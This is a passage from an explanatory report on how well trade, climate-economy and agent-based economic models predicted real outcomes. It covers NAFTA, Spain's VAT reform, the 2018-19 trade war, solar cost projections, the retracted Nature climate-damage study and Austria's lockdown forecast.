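The choice of which trade flows to include can greatly change how accurate a model appears. Fox and colleagues left out trade between Canada and Mexico, which every model predicted badly. Their reasons were that it made up about 1% of NAFTA trade and that data errors are more likely when flows are small. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation for standard GTAP falls from 0.86 to about 0.06 when those 16 flows are included. Most of the drop comes from two tiny wood flows, which grew by 846% and 1,580%. Leaving out small flows makes sense for estimating national welfare, but flows that start near zero are the most relevant cases for testing whether a model can predict new trade.

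The omission explains only part of the gap between the two studies. For the four flows that are not between Canada and Mexico, the correlation averages 0.85 for Shikher's model and 0.27 for Caliendo and Parro's, although both models build on Eaton and Kortum. Fox and colleagues used fewer, broader industries, in which changes in individual products tend to average out. They also measured import shares, so a rise in a country's total demand for a product does not count as an error. And they included the removal of non-tariff barriers, which in Mexico were even higher than the tariffs.

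Predictions can also correlate highly with actual changes while being far off in size. For the total exports and imports of the three countries, GTAP's predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. Yet GTAP predicted that Canadian exports would grow by 24%, about a third of the actual growth. Even the original Brown-Deardorff-Stern predictions have a correlation of 0.86 for these six totals, because they correctly showed Mexico's exports growing much more than the other five.

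### A tax reform in Spain

CGE models have done better at predicting the effects of a tax reform. When Spain joined the European Community in 1986, a value-added tax replaced several indirect taxes, including one that firms paid on every sale along the production chain. Kehoe and five co-authors had modelled the reform, and Kehoe, Clemente Polo and Ferran Sancho later compared the model's results with the data.

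The main question was how tax revenue would change. The model predicted that indirect taxes, net of subsidies, would bring in an extra 3.3% of GDP, and they brought in an extra 2.4%. It predicted that tariff revenue would fall by 0.8% of GDP, and it fell by 0.6%. The correlation between predicted and actual changes across five parts of the public finances was 0.99. A high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only five numbers when one is much larger than the others, but the model also predicted the right direction of change for four of the five.

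The model's predictions for consumer prices seemed much worse until the researchers added other shocks that had hit Spain in the same year. Across nine categories of spending, the correlation between predicted and actual price changes was −0.08 with the reform alone and 0.94 with the other shocks included.

The model predicted that the reform alone would raise transport prices by 2.6%, but they fell by 4.0% in a year when the world oil price collapsed. With the other shocks included, the model predicted a fall of 6.2%. For food prices, it predicted a fall of 2.3% from the reform alone and a rise of 1.7% with the other shocks included. The actual rise was 1.8%.

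Adding known shocks afterwards is a reasonable way to test a model's equations, because the model was not meant to predict the oil price. It lets researchers choose which shocks to include, but the choice here did not improve every result, and the correlation for the public finances fell from 0.99 to 0.92.

This model did well on revenue while the NAFTA models did badly on trade, probably in part because revenue was easier to predict. The extra revenue from a sales tax depends mainly on the tax rate and on what people already buy, but to predict trade after NAFTA, a model had to identify products that firms were not yet exporting.

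### Separating the policy from other shocks

The Spanish price figures also reveal a weakness in using correlations to judge a model. A prediction of a policy's effect can be accurate and still look useless if larger shocks hit at the same time. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, make this objection to Kehoe's method in general. If a model predicts a policy's effects perfectly and the other shocks are unrelated to the policy, then

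correlation = 1/√(1 + V)

where V is the variance of the other shocks' effects divided by the variance of the policy's effects. If V is 99, a perfect model has a correlation of only 0.1.

They propose a test that other shocks do not distort in this way. It takes the following steps:

1. The observed change in each outcome, such as the price of an imported product, is the true effect of the policy plus the effect of everything else.
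2. Subtract the model's prediction of the policy's effect. If the prediction is right, only the effect of everything else remains.
3. Find a part of the policy change that is unrelated to everything else. For a trade war, this might be the differences between products in how much their tariffs rose.
4. If the prediction is right, the remainder from step 2 should therefore be uncorrelated with those tariff differences.
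5. To check this, multiply each remainder by the matching tariff difference and take the average. An average further from zero than chance would explain is evidence that the model has the policy's effects wrong.

An invented example with four products shows how this works. The tariff column gives each product's tariff change compared with the average change. One model predicts the effects of the tariffs correctly, and the other predicts effects half as large.

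| Product | Tariff change | Effect of other shocks | Observed price change | Correct model | Half-size model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +30 | +40 | +10 | +5 |
| B | +10 | −30 | −20 | +10 | +5 |
| C | −10 | +20 | +10 | −10 | −5 |
| D | −10 | −20 | −30 | −10 | −5 |

Both models have the same correlation with the observed changes, about 0.37, but the test distinguishes them. For the correct model, the remainders are 30, −30, 20 and −20, and multiplying each by its tariff change and averaging gives zero. For the half-size model, the remainders are 35, −25, 15 and −25, and the same calculation gives 50. The other shocks cancel exactly in this example but only roughly in real data, so the test needs thousands of products.

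One tariff can affect the prices of many products, so Adão and colleagues combine all the tariff changes instead of matching each product only with its own tariff. They do this using the model's estimates of how strongly each change affects each outcome, and they weight the outcomes by their importance for welfare. If the model's prediction for each outcome is wrong only by a constant factor, the resulting average is an estimate of the model's error in predicting welfare.

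They applied the test to the trade war of 2018–19, in which the United States raised tariffs on many imports and China and other countries retaliated. Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg, Patrick Kennedy and Amit Khandelwal had used a trade model to estimate that the United States lost $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Across more than 24,000 price and revenue changes, the correlation between the model's predictions and the data was 0.04. A perfect model would have a correlation that low if the other shocks had about 25 times the effect of the tariffs.

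The test did not reject the model's welfare prediction. The estimated average error was 0.15% of GDP, with a standard error of 0.23%, so chance could easily account for it. But the 95% range for the error runs from about −0.3% to +0.6% of GDP, which is far too wide to distinguish a loss of 0.04% from no effect.

Adão and colleagues changed the model's parameters to see whether the test could detect mistakes. The test rejected some altered versions, including several with a different elasticity of foreign demand for US goods. But it did not reject one whose welfare predictions were higher by 0.09% of GDP on average, a difference more than twice the predicted loss.

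The model did fail on some individual outcomes. It fitted export prices fairly well but had visible errors for import prices and tariff revenue. Such errors can cancel out when researchers add up welfare. For example, if importers pay less than the official tariff, a model that uses official rates will overstate both the rise in import prices, which hurts households, and the revenue, which benefits them. Errors that cancel for one set of tariffs may not cancel for another, which matters when searching for the best set.

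The test requires tariff changes that are unrelated to other shocks, but governments often set tariffs based on how an industry is doing. If a government protects industries that are already shrinking, the test may count the decline as an error in the model. The test can also miss an error that is the same size in every outcome, because it relies on differences between products with higher and lower tariffs.

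The objection weakens the evidence against the older models from the eight GTAP comparisons. The tariffs averaged only about 5% beforehand, so removing them may have affected trade much less than everything else that happened between 2002 and 2015. Two shocks were so large that Kehoe and colleagues excluded the trade flows they affected. The fracking boom raised petroleum from 2% to 34% of US exports to Chile, and mad cow disease helped push up the price of Australian beef in the United States. A GTAP correlation near zero could therefore mean that the model was wrong, or that it was right about effects too small to detect.

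Other shocks are a weaker excuse for the NAFTA predictions. Kehoe also measured how much actual growth rose, on average, with each extra point of predicted growth. For a correct model, this figure should be near 1 even when other shocks are large, provided that they are unrelated to the predictions. For Sobarzo's model it was −0.77, which is imprecise with only 21 industries but has the wrong sign. Using the little-traded share also revealed a pattern in the same noisy data that the models had missed, though tariffs may not fully explain it.

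### Wrong models and wrong tariffs

A prediction can also fail because the government did not do what the modeller assumed. In the wheat-and-cars example with an elasticity of 2, a 20% tariff lowers q by about 0.8%, and a 10% tariff lowers it by about 0.2%. If a government announces a 20% tariff and economists publish the 0.8% loss, but customs officers collect only 10%, the published loss is more than three times too large even though the model is exactly right.

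Researchers can separate a model's own error from the error caused by wrong tariff assumptions by running the original model again with the tariffs that importers actually paid. The change in the prediction is due to the wrong tariffs, and any remaining gap between the new prediction and the tariffs' true effect is the model's own error. Kehoe and colleagues could make a similar check for NAFTA because Caliendo and Parro had run their model both with the NAFTA tariff cuts alone and with other countries' tariff changes included. The average correlation between predictions and actual trade was close to zero in both cases, so wrong assumptions about other countries' tariffs do not explain the poor fit.

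The distinction matters greatly for the US tariffs of 2025, which the government announced, suspended and revised several times within months. A forecast from that April could describe tariffs that few importers paid. If the loss it predicted did not occur, that alone would be weak evidence that the model was wrong. An AI system that searches for the best tariff faces the same problem, because its score applies to the policy it chose, and the government may carry out a different one.

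Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's March 2026 estimate, which runs from a small gain to a small loss, cannot settle how good the earlier forecasts were. They used trade data from 2025 but still needed a model to work out what would have happened without the tariffs. Comparing an older forecast with their range therefore means comparing two models that may share assumptions. The test that Adão and colleagues propose would be more informative here, because tariffs rose by very different amounts for different products and countries in 2025. It would still need tariff differences unrelated to how each industry was already doing.

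## How climate-economy models compared with what happened

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) have a mixed record. Modellers greatly overestimated the future cost of solar power, and their projections of global emissions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Estimates of climate damage are the hardest to check, and in December 2025 three researchers retracted one of the most widely reported.

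*Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of model. Cost-benefit models, such as DICE, weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Process-based models describe energy and land use in much more detail and generally leave out the damage. They find the cheapest way to meet a target set outside the model, such as limiting warming to 2 °C. A process-based model is therefore already an optimizer, and an error in its technology costs can change the policy it selects.

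### Solar power became much cheaper than projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes cost projections from its large energy model. *A new perspective on decarbonising the global energy system* (Ives, Righetti and colleagues, 2021) collected the solar costs in the IEA's annual outlooks from 2001 to 2020. In 2010, the IEA projected that solar electricity would cost about $180 per megawatt-hour in 2035. The actual cost was already below $170 by 2013.

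The other outlooks had the same fault. The IEA kept projecting that costs would fall much more slowly than they were already falling. If the errors had been random, some projections would have been too high and others too low, as happens with oil prices. The IEA defends its projections by saying that each one depends on the other assumptions in its scenario. Ives and colleagues accept this but ask why the agency did not change those assumptions once the projections clearly conflicted with the data, from about 2010.

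IAMs had a similar problem. Ives and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Volker Krey and others in which every model assumed that solar equipment would cost more in 2050 than it already cost in the United States. Some modellers had also set a floor cost, a price below which the model never lets a technology fall. These are seven of the 16 floors that Ives and colleagues found, in 2020 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

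| Model and year | US price that year | Floor cost | Year the real price fell below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLES, 2000 | 13,465 | 2,400 | 2013 |
| TIMES, 2009 | 5,112 | 2,800 | 2013 |
| IMAGE, 2010 | 6,004 | 1,485 | 2017 |
| IMACLIM, 2012 | 4,628 | 1,958 | 2014 |
| POLES, 2014 | 1,952 | 1,212 | 2017 |
| WITCH, 2016 | 1,610 | 541 | Not by 2021 |
| REMIND, 2017 | 1,040 | 238 | Not by 2021 |

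Real prices had fallen below eight of the 16 floors by the time of the report. A 2014 study with POLES used a floor about half the one from 2000, and the price fell below the 2014 floor within three years.

### How the cost errors grew

Solar panels became cheaper as companies made more of them. Researchers describe this with an experience curve, also known as Wright's law:

cost = c₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

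Here X is the total amount ever installed, X₀ and c₀ are the starting amount and cost, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by a fixed share, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). Solar power's learning rate averaged about 20% for much of the last 40 years, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021), a guest article based on a review of 228 studies.

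A hypothetical example shows how a few cautious assumptions add up. A technology costs $100 per unit today, and the total installed grows by 40% a year.

| Assumptions | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|
| 20% learning rate, 40% growth | $34 |
| The same, with a floor cost of $50 | $50 |
| 10% learning rate, 40% growth | $60 |
| 20% learning rate, growth capped at 15% | $64 |
| 10% learning rate, growth capped at 15% | $81 |

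A model that searches for the cheapest energy system can make the error worse. It installs little of a technology that looks expensive, so little experience with it builds up and it stays expensive within the model.

Ives and colleagues list other likely causes, including outdated starting prices, limits on the share of solar and wind power in the grid, and overstated storage costs. They could not determine how much each mattered, partly because modellers seldom published their cost forecasts or explained them in detail.

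A later paper, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), also finds that most energy-economy models overestimated the costs of renewable technologies and underestimated how fast people would install them. The paper instead uses forecasting methods tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

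Even accurate cost forecasts would not settle what a government should do. Ives and colleagues describe two forecasting methods that performed about equally well on past data, one in which costs fall with time and another in which they fall with experience. If time alone lowers costs, a government can wait and buy cheaper panels later, but if experience lowers them, waiting delays the fall because early purchases make later ones cheaper.

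The Second World War provides some evidence on whether production experience lowers costs, because government orders drove production whether or not prices were falling. François Lafond and colleagues found that experience did lower costs in American wartime production, although general technical progress also contributed. According to a guest article in Carbon Brief, when Michael Grubb and two co-authors added this kind of learning to DICE, along with the slowness of energy systems to change, the recommended early investment rose several-fold.

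### Experts and simple curves

Governments without an energy model could ask experts what a technology will cost. In 2021, Meng, Anadon and colleagues compared experts' forecasts with projections from experience curves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that they found the projections had predicted energy costs better.

This supports using a model, but the model that did best was a formula with a few numbers. An IAM can contain an experience curve and still forecast costs poorly if it also has a floor cost or a cap on growth. Experts might even have done better than IAMs on solar power. A 2018 comparison that Wilson and colleagues cite found that experts expected renewable technologies to grow faster than IAMs projected.

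Experience curves need past data, which new technologies lack. Sievert and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much it needs to be customized, then used learning rates from similar technologies. They tested the method against the cost histories of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This suggests that experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting its future cost.

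Even a simple learning curve depends on the modeller's choices. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. Its cost projections differed materially when the structure of the learning model changed, such as whether manufacturers in one region learn from those in another, even though the learning rate stayed fixed.

### Emissions were sometimes higher and sometimes lower

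Wilson and colleagues describe how baseline scenarios produced for the IPCC in the late 1990s compared with later emissions. The projections were at first too high because of the Asian financial crisis and Russia's long economic transition. They then became too low as China rapidly expanded coal-fired power. The global financial crisis brought emissions back closer to the projections.

The models look better over a longer period. A study of several sets of IPCC scenarios found that fossil-fuel emissions, population, economic growth and energy use mostly stayed close to the middle projections from 1990 to 2020.

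That is a reasonable result for a forecast, but a total can be accurate because errors cancel out. Suppose a model predicts an economy of 10 units that emits 10 tons per unit, while the real economy reaches 8 units and emits 12.5 tons per unit. Both emit 100 tons, but the model has underestimated emissions per unit by a fifth, and these are mainly what a carbon tax affects.

Wilson and colleagues cite some evidence of errors in individual parts of the projections from integrated assessment models (IAMs). The models underestimated the growth of renewable energy, even when modellers assumed strict climate policies. They also underestimated how much lower energy demand contributed to falling emissions in 18 industrialized countries.

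### Why scenarios are hard to score

Most IAM results are scenarios, which describe what would happen if governments adopted certain policies and if population, technology and the economy developed in certain ways. A scenario has not failed if governments do something else. As with the 2025 tariffs, a fair test would rerun the model with the policies that governments actually adopted. For an IAM, that may mean including the policies of every major economy over several decades.

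Many process-based models calculate the cheapest route to a target, and some assume that everyone can foresee the next 100 years. Some of their scenarios were never meant to match what people would do. If a real energy system costs more than the calculated one, the only reason may be that people lack perfect foresight.

People can also respond to a scenario in a way that changes the outcome. Wilson and colleagues give the example of *The Limits to Growth*, whose 1970s scenarios are widely thought to have influenced how governments and others manage resources. If a warning leads people to prevent what it describes, later data will make the warning look wrong.

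Climate scientists now use different scenarios for different purposes. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) proposes medium scenarios based on current policy, low ones in line with international agreements, and high ones for exploring extreme risks. Only the medium scenarios can reasonably serve as forecasts, and only while current policy lasts.

Wilson and colleagues review six ways to evaluate process-based IAMs:

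| Method | What modellers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Start the model in a past year and compare its results with what followed | The future may work differently from the past |
| Near-term observations | Compare old projections with later data | Short-term shocks can hide long-term accuracy |
| Stylized facts | Check for broad patterns, such as richer countries using more electricity | A mismatch does not reveal its cause |
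| Model hierarchies | Compare a complex model with a simpler one | The simple model may omit what matters for the policy |
| Model comparison | Give many models the same assumptions | The models may share a mistake |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change the inputs and see how much the results move | The form of the model may still be wrong |

Only near-term observations test predictions that modellers made in advance. Historical simulations can also be demanding tests, but modellers often use them to improve the model. Wilson and colleagues list several, including simulations of US energy demand from 1960 to 1990 and of India's response to rising oil prices from 2003 to 2006. In each case, the modellers changed their assumptions to fit the data better. That may have improved the models, but the same data can no longer test them out of sample.

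A good fit to past data may not identify the right parameters, as with the elasticity in the wheat-and-cars example. One team found that several combinations of parameter values could broadly reproduce past energy use in transport.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because many share methods or components. This applies to the 30 global IAMs that produced the 1,134 scenarios used in the IPCC's fifth assessment report. Wilson and colleagues also warn that modellers may fall into groupthink and remove outliers. All the models in Krey's review projected that solar equipment would cost more in 2050 than it already did in the United States.

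Wilson and colleagues argue that IAMs are meant to help people understand their options, and that no evaluation will make them reliable predictors of the future. This is a fair defence of a scenario whose assumptions did not come true, but it is weaker for a recommended energy mix, because the recommendation depends on accurate predictions of what the alternatives will cost.

### A damage function learned from data

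No one can compare a predicted loss for 2050 with the actual loss, even in 2050, because no one will be able to observe how rich the world would have been without further warming. But economists can check whether an estimate stays about the same under reasonable changes to its data and methods.

One estimate that has had unusually close scrutiny comes from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used past weather and economic growth in regions within countries to estimate how climate affects growth. In simplified form, their equation was

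growth = usual growth + β₀ΔT₀ + β₁ΔT₁ + … + β₁₀ΔT₁₀ + other causes

where ΔT₀ is this year's change in temperature, ΔT₁ is last year's, and so on for ten years. Each β measures how strongly one of those changes affects growth now. The full version also included daily temperature swings, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme rain.

The researchers chose the form of the equation, and a computer then found the values of β that best fitted the data.

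Kotz and his co-authors projected that global income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. They estimated the damage at $38 trillion a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. They also projected a 62% loss of GDP by 2100 under high emissions. Critics quoted by Retraction Watch (2025) said that loss was roughly three times similar earlier estimates.

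Seven months after publication, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the new damage function in its climate scenarios, which banks and regulators use to assess financial risks. In the previous version, projected losses of global GDP in 2050 ranged from 2% if the world moved to net-zero emissions to 5% under current policies. In the new version, the range was 7% to 15% (NGFS 2024).

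Most of the increase in estimated damage came from letting past weather affect growth for up to ten years. The equation has 11 temperature terms, one for the current year and one for each of the ten years before it. If each term lowers growth by 0.5 percentage points per degree, a lasting rise of 1 °C eventually lowers income by about 5.5%, compared with 0.5% if only the current year is included.

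NGFS warned users that the estimates were highly uncertain and that they left out some risks, such as climate tipping points. Users could not have learned about an error in the data from this warning.

### One country's data

In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published a critique in *Nature*, for which they repeated the analysis leaving out one country at a time. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%, and the loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%. Leaving out any other country made little difference. Hsiang gave these figures in the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*.

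The data showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000. The World Bank's figures for the country's growth over the past 40 years range from a 0.2% fall to a 7.7% rise. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 were wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. GDP therefore appeared to collapse when the data switched to another source in 2000.

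One bad number can have a large effect because standard fitting methods give extra weight to extreme values. Suppose a researcher has 100 observations, half from years that were 1 °C warmer than usual and half from years that were 1 °C cooler. If growth is the same in both groups, the estimated effect of temperature is zero. Adding one warm year with a false growth figure of −90% changes the estimate to a fall in growth of about 0.9 percentage points per degree of warming, although the correct data show no effect.

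Kotz and his co-authors corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that compared one data source with another, and allowed for more complicated long-term economic trends. With these changes, their central estimate of the loss by mid-century fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%.

They defended the changes by saying that each one responded to the critics and that the main result survived. Hsiang objected that researchers should not alter their method to reach a result they prefer and called the approach "antithetical to the scientific method".

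Correcting a country's data is usually better than discarding it. But the revision also made other changes, which may have offset the correction, so the similar total does not show that the Uzbek error was harmless. The Potsdam Institute reported that the revised estimate without Uzbekistan stayed within the main uncertainty range, but the revised range was wide.

### More regions without much more information

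A second critique concerned the uncertainty. Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute, argued that Kotz and his co-authors had treated regions of the same country as independent evidence. The data averaged about 20 regions per country, but a national recession or boom affects most of them together, so 20 regions may provide little more evidence than one.

Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, measured this using the part of growth that the equation did not explain. Between regions of the same country, its average correlation was 0.65. A standard formula shows why this matters. When m regions have correlation ρ, their average contains as much information as

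m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent regions. For 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is about 1.5. The exact loss of information about climate effects also depends on how much the weather differs between regions, but uncertainty estimates that ignore the correlation are too narrow.

Schötz repeated the analysis while allowing for correlation within countries. In his version, the damage under high and low emissions did not become statistically distinguishable before 2100, compared with 2049 in the original study. Annual average temperature, the most important variable in the original, no longer had a significant effect, and his simplified check favoured an equation with no climate variables.

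These data, analysed in this way, cannot reliably measure the economic damage from climate change. That does not mean there is no damage, and Schötz himself writes that climate change poses substantial risks.

In their revision, Kotz and his co-authors allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The likely range of losses widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The Potsdam Institute (2025) told Retraction Watch that they chose this cut-off because correlations declined with distance. They also published results with other cut-offs and with regions grouped by country.

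Schötz replied that the revision still ignored many strong correlations, because regions in the same economy move together even when they are far apart. His figures support this. Within a country, the average correlation was 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 for regions further apart. Between countries, it was 0.17 for the closer regions and about zero for the more distant ones. Correlation may seem to fade with distance mainly because distant regions are usually in different countries. The range of 6–31% is probably still too narrow.

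### The retraction and what followed

The researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025, saying the changes were "too substantial for a correction". The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the original oversight and announces plans to submit a new version for peer review.

The researchers still defend their broad conclusions that climate change does substantial economic harm, that this harm costs more than ambitious emission cuts, and that poor countries suffer most. They now estimate the damage at $32 trillion a year, about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

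NGFS had told users in its earlier notice that the revision had "limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to take the retraction into account when using the damage estimates. It also promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. The NGFS publications list showed no new long-term scenarios as of 19 October 2026.

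Many of NGFS's other results were unaffected by the error. For example, NGFS estimated that reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would require a carbon price of about $300 a ton by 2035. That estimate depends on the cost of cutting emissions. The damage function could have little effect on it, because NGFS had already chosen the target. If a model had used the same damage function to choose the target, the error could have changed the recommended policy.

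Economists still disagree about the size of the damage. *Climate economics isn't broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute, reports that the institute's researchers used different data and found losses of the same order of magnitude as Kotz and his co-authors did. This supports the claim that losses are large, but it doesn't help choose between 6% and 19%, which are also of roughly the same order of magnitude. The article also mentions Hopper's (2026) criticism that adding up effects over so many years probably exaggerated the damage.

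The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks and governments use a range of damage projections instead of a single study. Using a range would have reduced the influence of the Uzbek data, but it would not correct for anything that all the projections leave out. *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK* describes existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain".

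### Whether the errors point the same way

If IAMs always made climate action look less worthwhile than it is, governments could compensate by cutting emissions more than the models recommend. The solar projections erred in this direction by making clean energy look too expensive. A government could have corrected that error by replacing the projected solar costs with costs from an experience curve, without waiting for a better IAM.

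Other technologies may not need the same correction. Ives and colleagues note that the average cost of nuclear electricity has risen over the past 50 years. Experts in the 2018 comparison also expected less growth in nuclear power than IAMs projected. Making every low-carbon technology cheaper in a model could therefore introduce new errors.

The emissions projections had no consistent bias, and the damage estimates have errors in both directions. The Uzbek data raised the estimated loss by 13 percentage points, according to Hsiang's calculation. Leaving out tipping points probably lowers estimates, while ignoring people's ability to adapt raises them. The Potsdam Institute's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026), which presents a report by more than 70 scientists, states that the costs are greater than previously understood. That may be true of climate damage in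 general even though one prominent estimate was too high.

Errors in different parts of a model can cancel out, so correcting only one may make its advice worse. Suppose that cutting a share μ of emissions brings a benefit of bμ and costs aμ²/2. The best cut is then

μ = b/a

If the true values are b = 3 and a = 6, the best cut is 50%. A model that doubles both the benefit and the cost also gives 50%. If researchers then correct only the benefit, the damage function becomes more accurate, but the model gives 25%, and a government that cuts by that amount loses a quarter of the net gain it could have had.

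## How agent-based models compared with what happened

Until about 2020, economists rarely used agent-based models (ABMs) of whole economies to make forecasts. They judged a model by whether it produced realistic patterns, such as booms and busts or a few huge firms among many small ones. Several teams have since compared ABM forecasts with real data. The models forecast GDP about as accurately as simple statistical methods, and sometimes more accurately two or three years ahead. There is much less evidence on whether they predict the effects of policies.

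### What a modeller has to choose first

Before an ABM can forecast anything, the modeller has to choose the agents' rules, their starting positions and a large number of parameters. In the Austrian model by Poledna and colleagues, each firm sets its production plan by this rule:

planned output = last quarter's demand × (1 + g)

Here g is the growth that the firm expects. Every firm and household works out g from the same equation for total output Y:

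log Y(t) = α log Y(t−1) + β + random shock

This equation is an autoregression, which means it predicts a quantity from its own recent values. The simulated firms and households re-estimate α and β every quarter as new data arrive.

Firms' starting positions are harder to find, because official statistics rarely show what each firm owns and owes. For the euro area, Hommes and Poledna (2023) filled this gap with assumptions in *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*. They drew firm sizes from a statistical distribution and divided total business debt among firms in proportion to their capital. If real debt is more concentrated than that, the model may mispredict which firms fail in a recession.

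Poledna and colleagues took most parameters directly from national statistics, which left them little room to tune the model. For late 2010, for example, they had every simulated household spend 94% of its expected income on consumption. This partly answers the complaint that an agent-based model has enough free parameters to fit any data. But the modeller still chooses the rules, and very different rules can produce the same totals.

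Suppose a country has 100 households, half in the north and half in the south, and each earns €1,000 a month. Under rule set A, every household spends 80% of its income. Under rule set B, southern households spend everything and northern households spend 60%. Total spending is €80,000 either way. If incomes in the two regions always rise and fall by the same amount, data on total spending can't show which rule set is right.

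Now the government takes €100 from each northern household and gives it to a southern one. Rule set A predicts no change in total spending, while B predicts a rise of €2,000. If the goal is to raise spending, a search using B will favor the transfer, while a search using A will rate it no better than doing nothing. Data on individual households could show which rule set is right, but a longer record of totals could not.

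Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, found something similar when they applied the Austrian model to Italy. In one version, firms ignored expected growth and produced what customers had wanted last quarter. In another, firms followed trends, adding 1.3 times the latest change in demand. Neither change altered the GDP forecast errors by more than 7% at any horizon, and chance could explain the differences. The GDP record therefore provides little evidence about which rule Italian firms follow.

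### Forecasts for Austria

Poledna and colleagues simulated Austria with one agent for each of its firms and each of its roughly 8.9 million people. They started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it up to three years ahead, and averaged the results of 500 runs for each starting quarter. They compared its errors with those of several other models.

The simplest comparison model was an autoregression that predicts each variable from its own last value. Another was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard type at central banks, in which households and firms make the best plans they can given their expectations of the future. The table shows how each model's typical error compared with the autoregression's. A minus sign means a more accurate forecast than the autoregression's.

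| Variable | ABM, one year ahead | DSGE, one year ahead | ABM, three years ahead | DSGE, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +5.5% | +8.2% | +2.7% | −3.7% |
| Inflation | −1.5% | +9.6% | −0.2% | +14.9% |
| Household consumption | +2.0% | −30.5% | −19.7% | −49.0% |
| Investment | +4.6% | +10.5% | +5.7% | −0.4% |
| Short-term interest rate | −2.1% | +201.3% | +0.3% | +180.4% |

Chance could explain all these differences except the DSGE model's interest-rate errors and the one-year results for inflation. The agent-based model, with its millions of simulated people and firms, forecast GDP no better than one equation with two parameters. Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model can compete with standard ones, and the table supports that.

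The simulated firms themselves use an autoregression to predict growth, which Di Domenico and colleagues suggest is one reason the agent-based model and simple statistical models perform so similarly.

The ABM's GDP errors three years ahead were 49% smaller than those of a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several variables from the recent values of all of them. But the VAR was a weak benchmark, with a typical error of 5.8%, twice the simple autoregression's 2.9%.

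An ABM can also forecast individual industries, which an autoregression for GDP cannot. In forecasts three years ahead, the ABM's errors were 10% smaller than a VAR's for construction but nearly four times as large for real estate. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real-estate errors to the way national accountants estimate rents, which their model does not represent.

They also gave the models the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending. The autoregression's three-year error for GDP then fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. The ABM's error was 12% smaller than that, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing these values therefore reduced the error far more than using an ABM instead of an autoregression.

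All these tests used revised data, and Austria publishes its input-output tables with a delay of four to five years, so a forecaster working in 2012 would not have had the same information.

### The lockdown forecast

In April 2020, Poledna and colleagues published a forecast of the economic effects of Austria's first COVID-19 lockdown. Unlike the tests on older data, this was a prediction made before anyone knew the outcome. They fed four changes into the model:

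- restrictions on domestic production, estimated from new unemployment claims in each industry
- lower demand for exports
- a reduced supply of imports
- a government scheme that paid firms to keep staff on shorter hours.

Early in the pandemic, the model predicted that Austria's GDP would fall by slightly more than 6% in 2020, and it fell by 6.6%. However, the scenario assumed a shutdown that ended in mid-May, and Austria locked down again in November. If the later restrictions reduced GDP by more than about half a percent, the model overestimated the damage from everything else.

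For 2021, the model predicted growth of more than 2.5%. Poledna and colleagues noted that this agreed with Austria's main forecasting institutes, which expected 2.6% and 2.3%. The economy grew by more than 4%, so all three forecasts were too low.

Both figures, including the forecast of a 6% fall, combine the effects of the pandemic and the lockdown. Without any restrictions, exports would still have fallen and many people would still have avoided restaurants. A model could therefore get the total right and still attribute far too much of it to the lockdown.

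### How hard the rivals are to beat

Matching an autoregression can be a respectable result, because autoregressions are often hard to beat. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) compared forecasts of the US economy from 1992 to 2007, made using only the data available at the time. For output growth, simple autoregressions were usually best one quarter ahead and a DSGE model was best two years ahead. For inflation, the results were reversed. The rankings also changed over time.

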